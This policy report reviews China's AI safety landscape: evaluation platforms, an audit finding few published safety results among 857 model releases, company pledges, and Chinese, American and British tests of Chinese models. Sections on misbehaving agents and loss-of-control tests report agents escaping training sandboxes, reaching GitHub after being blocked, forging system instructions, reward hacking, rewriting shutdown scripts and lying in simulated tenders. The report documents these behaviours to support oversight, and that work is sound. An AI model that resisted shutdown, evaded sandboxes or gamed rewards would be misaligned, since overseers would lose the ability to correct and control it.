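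Testing tools have spread further than training methods. Shanghai AI Lab's OpenCompass is a widely used platform for evaluating models, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. It includes other groups' safety tests, such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model's answers are true. Developers who use OpenCompass are using a Chinese platform, but the safety tests they run on it may come from elsewhere.

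Chinese testing methods have also drawn some attention from foreign companies. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation, released two international standards for testing the security of language models and generative AI. Ant Group employees wrote most of the standard on language models. Participants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia helped write or review the two standards, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Foreign engineers therefore know about the methods, but helping with a standard doesn't commit their employers to using it.

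Agent security research may be put into practice sooner, because a developer can add a guardrail or fix a flaw without retraining a model. Shanghai AI Lab released AgentDoG, a monitor that flags unsafe actions by agents and explains how they went wrong. Anyone can download it in three sizes. Concordia AI reports that CAICT and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a patch.

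Standards could also lead developers to apply the research to their products. China Mobile, a lead drafter of the mandatory agent standard, also helped write the study of agents in dilemmas. If the drafters turn experiments like those on shutdown and self-replication into required tests, developers will have to run those tests before they can sell their agents in China.

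## What Chinese AI companies publish about their safety work

Most Chinese AI companies leave safety test results out of the documents they publish with their models. Developers usually release a model with a technical report, or a shorter document called a model card, that describes the training and gives scores on common benchmarks. It can also include safety results, such as how often the model answered harmful requests or how much it could help with a cyberattack. Those results would let outsiders see whether the company tests for the dangers that Chinese researchers now often write about.

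ZDNet Korea reports that nine of the 13 developers in Concordia AI's 2025 review had published technical reports, but only three of the nine gave concrete safety test results. None gave results on severe risks such as loss of control or misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Counting by company can overstate how much is disclosed, because a developer with one result for one model counts as much as a developer that reports on every model.

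Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax have since published documents for their stock market listings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* noted in February 2026 that these gave a new view of how major developers talk about safety. But in such documents, companies describe risks to the business for investors, and they can do so at length without reporting any test results.

### The audit of 857 releases

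In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published an audit that counted models instead of companies. It covers nine developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers collected 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026, 741 for products and 116 for research, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). They recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether the weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results.

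A result counted only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about a particular model. It could concern harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A general claim that the company had evaluated the model or trained it to be safe did not count, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

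| Releases, 2021 to 15 September 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All releases in the audit | 857 | 100% |
| With a safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| With a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| With a result only after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The results published by launch and after launch total 25, six short of 31, perhaps because SemiAnalysis could not date the other six. Another 13 releases had no result but are not among the 813, so they probably came with statements too general to count.

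Late results had a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), a Russian summary of the audit. After six weeks, thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model, and the company can't take it back. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can still fix it after a late result.

Of the nine documents available by launch, four described behavioural safety. Only three covered abilities in cyberattacks or biology, and Z.ai's document for GLM-5.3 came closest to properly assessing them. This may be a small advance on 2025, when Concordia AI found no results on the most severe risks, although a test of hacking ability would not necessarily have changed that finding. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyberattacks,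 biology and loss of control.

### How much the percentage depends on the unit

SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately, and did not apply the main model's results to the others. Developers often release a model in several sizes, with more than one version of each. If a company releases ten of these together and publishes safety results only for the largest, the audit counts one release in ten as having results, whereas counting by model family would give one in one.

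The strict rule makes sense because a small version of a model may have weaker safeguards than the large one, and further training for a special purpose can damage safeguards that worked before. But under this rule, 3.6 percent is a poor estimate of how often companies say something specific about safety when they launch a new generation of models.

Counting model families instead of individual releases could raise the share with published results considerably. If the 857 releases came in families of five on average, there were about 171 families. The 31 results could cover at most 31 of these, or 18 percent, and the nine results available by launch could cover at most 5 percent. With families of ten, the upper limits would be 36 percent and just over 10 percent, so about nine in ten families would still have had no published result at launch. Leaving out the research models makes little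 difference, since 31 results among 741 product models would be 4.2 percent.

The long period also lowers the percentage if companies have become more open recently. There is some sign of this among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer and are mostly quite new. About 7 percent of them had published results, roughly twice the share for all releases, although SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap because the other 93 percent had none. Disclosure has probably improved a little for newer models, though it also matters most for them.

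SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages, because companies name model sizes and versions differently. A single safety result would give a developer with two listed versions a score of 50 percent, but one with 50 listed versions a score of 2 percent. The audit also has no comparable figures for American developers, so it cannot show by itself that Chinese companies disclose less than others.

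### What the regulator sees and the public doesn't

Chinese companies run many tests that they don't publish, so a missing result does not prove that a company skipped the test. SemiAnalysis limits its finding to the documents it examined. The safety assessment report that a company files with the CAC runs to more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, and the CAC has received over 6,000 filings. Alibaba has 67 registered products and algorithms, Huawei has ten and DeepSeek has three. The CAC must therefore hold a large archive of test results that outsiders cannot read.

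However, most of this testing concerns political and social content. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan describes a burdensome system that takes up many hours of employees' time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on such content. If companies published summaries of their filings, they would disclose much more without running any new tests, but readers would still learn little about frontier risks.

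ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a round of CAICT tests in June and July for which Chinese companies could register their models. Certificates and published results were to follow. Entry is voluntary, so companies that expect to do badly can stay out.

In a public document about its models, DeepSeek writes that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems for managing risk, Arab48 reports. Outsiders can't tell from this which version it tested or how well the model did. But DeepSeek has also published an unfavorable result. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a 2025 article from the China Media Project, DeepSeek's technical papers give a jailbreaking rate up to three times as high as for equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company claims that a "risk control system"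 solves the problem. Because DeepSeek published the rate, readers can question that claim. The system presumably protects the service on DeepSeek's website but not copies that people have downloaded.

According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to carry out or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), so it is unsurprising that they publish little when no rule requires it.

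### Accounts of agents that misbehave

Some developers have been more open about problems during training. Alex Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed Chinese laboratories' technical papers from 2026 for his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. He found that all the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended.

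Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek each reported agents that looked for answers outside their sandbox, the closed environment for training and tests, by using its network access. Some went to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek, which gave the most detail, reported that its model found another way to reach GitHub after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively".

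Alibaba's Qwen team argued in a June paper that developers cannot patch reward hacking, because prolonged training towards an imperfect goal inevitably produces it. In September another Alibaba paper compared the company's latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, but Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Alibaba deserves some credit for publishing an unfavourable finding about its own model, even if a competitor did worse.

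These accounts have gaps. MiniMax has written candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to leave the sandbox. Moonshot has not written about this either, although an American start-up saw Kimi K3 try to leave its sandbox in August. None of the papers describes an agent that broke through a properly configured sandbox or caused an incident in someone else's systems, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator with evidence of either.

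That silence is less reassuring because companies don't have to tell the public about such incidents. Chinese rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai's experience suggests that companies may not be free to publish even when they want to. It built a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had identified, then took it down, and the company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases. Officials have reason to control news of unfixed flaws, which attackers could use, but Z.ai had claimed that every flaw on its list was already public.

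### The commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, signed the safety pledge launched by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. According to Concordia AI, they promised to have safety teams and run safety tests, and to improve the security of their data, software and hardware. They also promised to be more transparent, allow outside oversight, and research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

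CAICT asked the signatories to report on their progress by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluations. It planned to compile the best practices for the industry. It also encouraged the signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred to the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Concordia AI took this follow-up as a sign of serious intent, although the commitments have no binding enforcement mechanism. The reports were to go to CAICT, so a company could comply fully without publishing anything.

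The best public evidence that companies are complying with their commitments is in research, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have both published work on misbehaving agents since signing. DeepSeek's description of its evaluations is consistent with the promise on testing, as are the filings that companies have to make anyway. Outsiders can say little about the security of the companies' data and equipment.

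The evidence on transparency is much worse. At least six of the nine companies SemiAnalysis audited had signed, but the audit found very few results. The promise was also vague enough that a company could publish one extra page and claim to have kept it. SemiAnalysis recorded every release date, so researchers could test the promise by comparing the signatories' releases before and after December 2024.

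The 2024 Seoul summit commitments, which three Chinese companies signed, put more emphasis than the December pledge on defining unacceptable levels of risk. That makes them easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published its thresholds. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, which is clearer evidence of a broken commitment than anything available on the December pledge.

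### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades leading developers. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above the C range. Z.ai and DeepSeek were in the D range and Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

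DeepSeek and Alibaba failed on safety frameworks, and none of the three Chinese companies had a public one. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also says that none of the leading Chinese companies has published one. It adds that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its V3.2 model. The post argues that the Chinese government already has the tools to require such frameworks and that they would serve its stated goals.

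The grades and the audit partly measure the same thing, because some of the index's categories directly assess what companies have published. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would do badly in both. Every company in the index also did very poorly on plans for controlling superintelligent systems, so the low Chinese grades partly reflect an industry-wide problem. Z.ai had at least indicated that it was working on a plan.

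The reviewers credited Chinese companies with stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because of China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting and its voluntary national standards. This is fair, but incident reports go to the authorities, so the reporting rule makes companies accountable to the state and doesn't inform the public.

### New measures in autumn 2026

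Concordia AI reported several new steps by companies in September and October 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. DeepSeek worked on reducing reward hacking by agents.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 is probably the most significant of these measures. A staged release lets a developer see how the first users misuse a model while it can still change its plans for a wider release. GLM-5.3 also came closest to having a published assessment of dangerous abilities, so Z.ai seems to have gone further than its Chinese competitors in both areas. Moonshot's curbs address a frontier risk directly, but limits on a company's own service do not apply to anyone who runs downloaded weights. ByteDance's department could lead to more and better testing if it has enough staff and the power to delay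 a product.

Four companies took these steps within about seven weeks, which is probably not a coincidence. Three of the steps concern what agents or hackers could do with a capable model, and they came around the time that the regulator warned about models escaping test environments and Framework 3.0 was published. The steps look like an early response to cyber risk. They are not yet a trend in disclosure, because each company did something different and most of the steps produced no test results. A new department and a limit on use would not have raised SemiAnalysis's figures even if they had come before its cut-off date.

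Companies are also under strong pressure to release quickly. SecurityLab reports that a government plan aims to raise adoption of new smart devices and agents above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The evidence of a trend would be stronger if a second company staged a release, or if most of the nine companies published safety results when they launched their next main model.

### Why papers can multiply while disclosure stays low

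Concordia AI counted 57 papers for April 2026, nearly twice the number of releases for which SemiAnalysis found a safety result in almost six years. The papers and the release documents mostly come from different people. University researchers build their careers by publishing, and a model's failure can make a good paper. A company that publishes the same failure may help its competitors, worry its customers and attract the regulator's attention.

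When a company releases a model's weights, outside papers can take the place of its own disclosure. Any university group can test the model and publish its findings, which adds to the count of safety papers even if the developer has published nothing about safety. These papers can help people decide whether to use the model, but they usually appear after the launch and can't cover models that the company keeps for its own use.

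More papers from companies would not necessarily mean more disclosure either. Alibaba's paper on rewarding coding agents studies a general safety problem and does not show users how any particular Qwen release behaves. The paper count is therefore very little evidence of whether developers test their own models before release. If each of the nine companies published one full safety report a year on its most capable model, the reports would add little to a database that grows by dozens of papers a month. But they would be far better evidence of such testing than another year of growth in the paper count.

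## What tests of Chinese models show

Newer Chinese models seem better than older ones at refusing harmful requests. They can also do more damage when their safeguards fail, and they have not clearly become easier to control. Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of the evidence comes from two research groups in Beijing, a state think tank, and the American and British governments. These testers measure different things, and none set out to learn whether safety standards or research papers had any effect.

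### What a safety test measures

Tests of dangerous ability measure how much harm a model could help with if it cooperated fully. Testers may give it virology exam questions or tell it to break into a simulated company network, and they switch off its filters where they can. Refusal tests measure how many plainly harmful requests the model turns down. To measure resistance to misuse, testers try to get around the refusals with jailbreaks. A model that refuses almost everything when asked directly may refuse very little under attack. For loss of control, testers also watch what a model does unprompted, such as lying about its work or interfering with a shutdown.

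Each of these results means little without the others. Suppose one model can complete 2 percent of a set of harmful tasks and refuses none, while another can complete 60 percent but refuses 95 percent of requests. Out of 100 requests, the weak model would give about two useful answers and the strong one about three, so the strong model would be slightly more dangerous despite its much better safeguards.

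Results also depend on how testers access the model, because guardrails that run on the developer's servers, such as filters on requests and answers, do not come with downloaded weights.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of the first report, each model has a Capability Score and a Safety Score, both based mainly on public benchmarks.

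Concordia AI also publishes a Risk Index for each domain. The summary gives no formula, but the group considers models with high capability and low safety the riskiest. Such an index can rise even when safeguards have not changed. If it were capability multiplied by the share of safety points that a model misses, a model with 60 for capability and 70 for safety would have an index of 18. A successor with 80 for capability and the same safety score would have an index of 24, and its developer would have to raise the safety score to 77.5 to keep the index at 18.

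| Domain | Rise in the record Risk Index over a year | Some results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | four models beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols; on one test, 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Chemical risks | 17% | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions, little better than a year earlier |
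| Loss of control | 50% | only four models scored above 80 for honesty, and 30% scored below 50 |

The percentages in the second column track the highest index any model has reached so far. This record can't fall, even if every new model is safer than the last, and a single developer can set it. The trends for individual model families are more useful. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. Their newer models were probably not less capable, so the fall suggests that their safeguards improved. In contrast, the biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply.

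The GPT and Claude families kept a low index in every domain, and only they consistently scored above 80 in a test with 31 jailbreak methods. That puts their two American developers ahead of all the Chinese ones, but other American models did less well. Google's did not consistently score above 80, and xAI's Grok showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. Concordia AI found a clearer pattern among reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but only about as safe.

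Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026, published that May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. One plausible reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and reward the model for declining them. China's registration rules also already require tests of refusal. No comparable method exists for training an agent not to cheat or resist correction, and Alibaba's Qwen team has argued that developers cannot patch reward hacking.

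The group launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. An update on 12 August reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The rises in the first report were 17 to 50 percent, and the use of a threshold could account for almost all of the difference. If an index counted only points above 60, for example, a 13 percent improvement in a model's score, from 62 to 70, would raise its index fivefold, from two points to ten. A threshold may still be the right way to measure risk, since a model that can almost complete an attack does little harm. But the new indices are comparable with those from 2025 only if Concordia AI has recalculated the older models' indices by the same method.

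### Successive versions of DeepSeek

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test. It compares the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The tests cover the platform's four domains plus harmful manipulation, with and without guardrails.

Concordia AI concluded that the new model was substantially safer than the previous version. The new model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. It can help a user find and exploit software flaws but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeds human baselines on some benchmarks and may make certain laboratory work easier for untrained people.

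The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

In the tests for loss of control, the model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. But without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution about these figures because the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown benchmark as a test. That could lower the rate, if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being watched, or raise it, if the model treats the scenario as a puzzle and does things it would not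 do to a real operator.

A second Beijing group, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the group ran 34 evaluations and found the model safer than earlier V4 systems in several of them, including blackmail scenarios. After a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but in 2 percent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere. This model, too, often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

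One added instruction therefore changed the result by 37 points, which could easily hide a real improvement between two model versions or create a false one. Researchers comparing versions have to keep the wording of the test exactly the same.

Both groups found progress within a single model line, but many other things changed over the same months. China's generative AI standard took effect in November 2025, before DeepSeek released any V4 model, so its taking effect can't have caused the difference between one V4 version and the next.

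Evidence from other laboratories is broader but even less useful for identifying a trend. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In one simulated business tender, agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about what they could do. Researchers have seen the same behaviour in American models. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded shutdown outside a test. The number of such studies is a poor measure of how badly models behave, because it rises when more researchers look for misbehaviour. If the number of Chinese safety papers keeps growing, reports of misbehaving models should also increase,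 even if the models improve.

### CAICT's benchmark

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 to test models for harmful content, resistance to attack and application safety. The AI Industry Alliance helps persuade companies to take part. According to Concordia AI, the benchmark results published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than originally planned.

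In July 2025 CAICT ran coding tests on 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes. CAICT concluded that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

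CAICT's tests came more than a year after TC260 issued its technical document on generative AI and a few months before the national standard took effect. Neither document calls for testing whether a model will write an attack program for a user, so a company could follow both and still release a model with this weakness. The results are therefore not evidence that either document failed. Nine of the 15 models came from one company, so the averages mostly describe its Qwen models.

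CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark in February 2026, adding tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. Only three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority and observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on domestic laws and values than foreign evaluations do.

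The published tests lag behind version 2.0. The first results of 2026 covered agents on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. For the June and July round, ChinAI lists tests of coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated agents, among others. Concordia AI noted that the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

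CAICT usually publishes its results without the models' names, so outsiders can't follow one model from round to round. It wrote in its November 2025 report that a Chinese reasoning model released that year had produced 200 percent more harmful content under attack. That could be an important warning, but nobody else can check it without the model's name or the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent.

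### American and British government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their tasks.

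The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test design favoured the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* explains that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without the company's filters. It can't have done the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those models' weights. The results are therefore a fair measure of what an attacker can do with a downloaded DeepSeek model, but they probably overstate the difference between the companies' online services. The best match is gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with open weights.

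A second objection concerns CAISI's motive. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. Chinese regulators test whether models depart from the party's line. Official assessments in both countries therefore cover a model's politics, and readers have to separate those findings from the results on attacks and malware.

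CAISI's later tests have focused on capability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April and reported that the lag was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that Artificial Analysis's independent index shows a roughly constant gap. This dispute matters less for safety than for commerce, because a model eight months behind is less dangerous than today's leaders but does not have better safeguards.

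The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, shortly before the company was due to release its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The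 exact ExploitBench scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
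| Complete attacks on the network | not given | 1 in 10 attempts | up to 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can break into small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. One success shows that the attack is possible, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not conflict with Shanghai AI Lab's PACEbench in 2025, where real defences stopped every model.

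The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The same test did not assess this for the American models, because the testers had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The table therefore compares the models' abilities and does not show which country's developers protect their models better.

### Who pays and who chooses

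| Tests | Funding and ties | Who chooses the models | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's platform | the group's own project | Concordia AI | scores by model and developer |
| Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment | DeepSeek paid | DeepSeek commissioned a test of one model | full report, with competitors named |
| Fangcun AI | no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek | Fangcun AI | report on a named model |
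| CAICT, 2026 round | think tank under the industry ministry | companies register | certificates and results, usually anonymous in the past |
| CAISI and UK AISI | their governments | the institutes; US policy directs CAISI to Chinese models | reports on named models |

DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and had no right to revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms, and the published report includes many unflattering findings. There is still a selection effect, because a developer with a worse model can choose not to commission a report. Concordia AI also has a reason to want more customers, which could make it more lenient. Fangcun's similar findings offer some reassurance about this, since it tested a different DeepSeek model without the company's funding.

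### Why the tests do not show what standards or papers achieved

Safeguards against misuse improved in the months after the generative AI standard took effect, while Chinese safety papers were growing in number. This timing is consistent with China's approach having worked, but it is equally consistent with several other explanations.

The models also became more capable in the same period, and capability and safety are hard to separate. A more capable model is better at recognising a disguised harmful request, so its refusal rate can rise without any new safety work. It is also better at recognising a test. Developers had other reasons to act. Foreign customers read the CAISI results, and competitors in the United States had shown that much lower jailbreak rates were possible. No Chinese standard in force requires developers to hold back a model's weights for safety evaluation, but *GLM-5.3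 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of evaluation with security partners because of the model's hacking skills.

The standard's content is another reason for doubt. It sets pass marks for political content, discrimination and similar risks, while Concordia AI and the foreign institutes test for hacking, weapons and loss of control. A direct effect should show up first in the subjects the standard covers, which the frontier tests largely leave out. The standard might still have helped indirectly, for instance by making companies hire people who write refusal tests.

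The tests keep changing. CAICT and Concordia AI both introduced version 2.0 of their tests in 2026, and new benchmarks appear often. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed one five days after CAICT's new version. Testers have to replace old questions because models start to score near the maximum on them or the questions end up in training data. Each replacement improves the test but means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

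Users can strip the safety controls from an open-weight model, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and no test before release can account for that. A refusal rate of 95 percent, for example, applies only to the version the developer uploaded. A modified copy may refuse nothing, in which case only the ability scores still apply. Better refusals in open-weight models may therefore do little to reduce the danger from determined attackers, though they still help against casual misuse.

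### A comparison that could show an effect

Researchers can still download and run many old open-weight models, so a proper comparison is also possible. They could put the same new, unpublished questions to successive versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM from before and after the standard. Half the questions would cover risks in the standard, such as discrimination, and half would cover harms it leaves out, such as help with biological weapons. American open-weight models from the same periods would serve as a control group.

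The estimate would be the extra improvement on the subjects in the standard among Chinese models, minus the same quantity among American ones:

effect = (Chinese change on covered subjects − Chinese change on other subjects) − (American change on covered subjects − American change on other subjects)

Suppose the Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 25 points on covered subjects and 15 on the others, while the American models' rate rose by 10 points on both. The estimate would be 10 points. General progress in training models would cancel out, as long as it affected both groups of subjects similarly.

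With refusal rates near 80 percent and 300 questions in each of the eight combinations, the margin of error would be about 13 points, too wide to detect that effect. With 2,000 questions in each, it would be about 5 points. The researchers would also need to test several model families, because one company's change of direction could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a standard.

A before-and-after comparison should include models from before 2024. Companies had been using TC260's technical document, which has much the same tests as the standard, since February 2024, so a comparison around the standard's start in November 2025 would probably find little change even if the rules had worked. Tests of archived weights can't measure what companies did to comply outside the model, such as adding keyword filters to their own services, and the old services no longer exist to test.

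To measure the effect of a safety method described in a paper, a developer could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the method and one without, and let outsiders attack both. The developer would also have to disclose whether its released product uses the method, which companies rarely do.

The mandatory standard on AI agents offers a better opportunity because it is unfinished. Testers could measure now how often the main Chinese agents interfere with a shutdown, then repeat the test with identical wording after the draft appears and again after the standard takes effect. They could test both the public services and the downloaded models. Fangcun's 39 percent and Concordia AI's 40 and 12 percent could serve as baselines for DeepSeek, but testers would also need comparable figures for agents outside China and tests that the models are less likely to recognise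 as tests.

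## What interviews, staffing and funding show

No public source gives figures for how many people in China work full time on frontier AI safety or how much funding their work receives. Outsiders have to rely on accounts from visitors who talked to Chinese researchers, officials and company staff, on general statistics about charity, and on institutions' own disclosures.

### How far to trust the field reports

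Much of the interview evidence comes from the World AI Conference (WAIC), which ran in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026. Asia Society published accounts by two of its fellows who attended, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, agreed not to name anyone he met on his visit that month. Graylin also leaves his contacts unnamed and rarely gives numbers, so his "several" could mean three people or ten.

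The people a visitor can interview at a conference are also a selected group. Those who talk to foreigners there often do international exchange as part of their job, and they know that the visitors may publish. Organisers kept Labenz out of a few private meetings because they thought participants would be more comfortable without a podcaster in the room.

The observers have their own policy views. Labenz wanted to rebut the argument that the United States cannot regulate AI because of China, and Anthropic sponsored the episode. Graylin favours removing a few Chinese companies from American restriction lists as a trial. Triolo argued for independent evaluators on a panel at WAIC. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, which sells advice on Chinese policy, says on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem.

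Their reports are most credible where they weaken the observer's own argument. Labenz concedes that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and Graylin, who wants more cooperation, found little interest at the laboratories in the risk of losing control of AI.

### Two accounts of one conference

| Subject | Graylin | Triolo |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | follow government rules and already find them burdensome | appear beside evaluators and standards bodies at workshops |
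| Regulators | focus on information security and content | rely on overlapping institutions instead of one agency |
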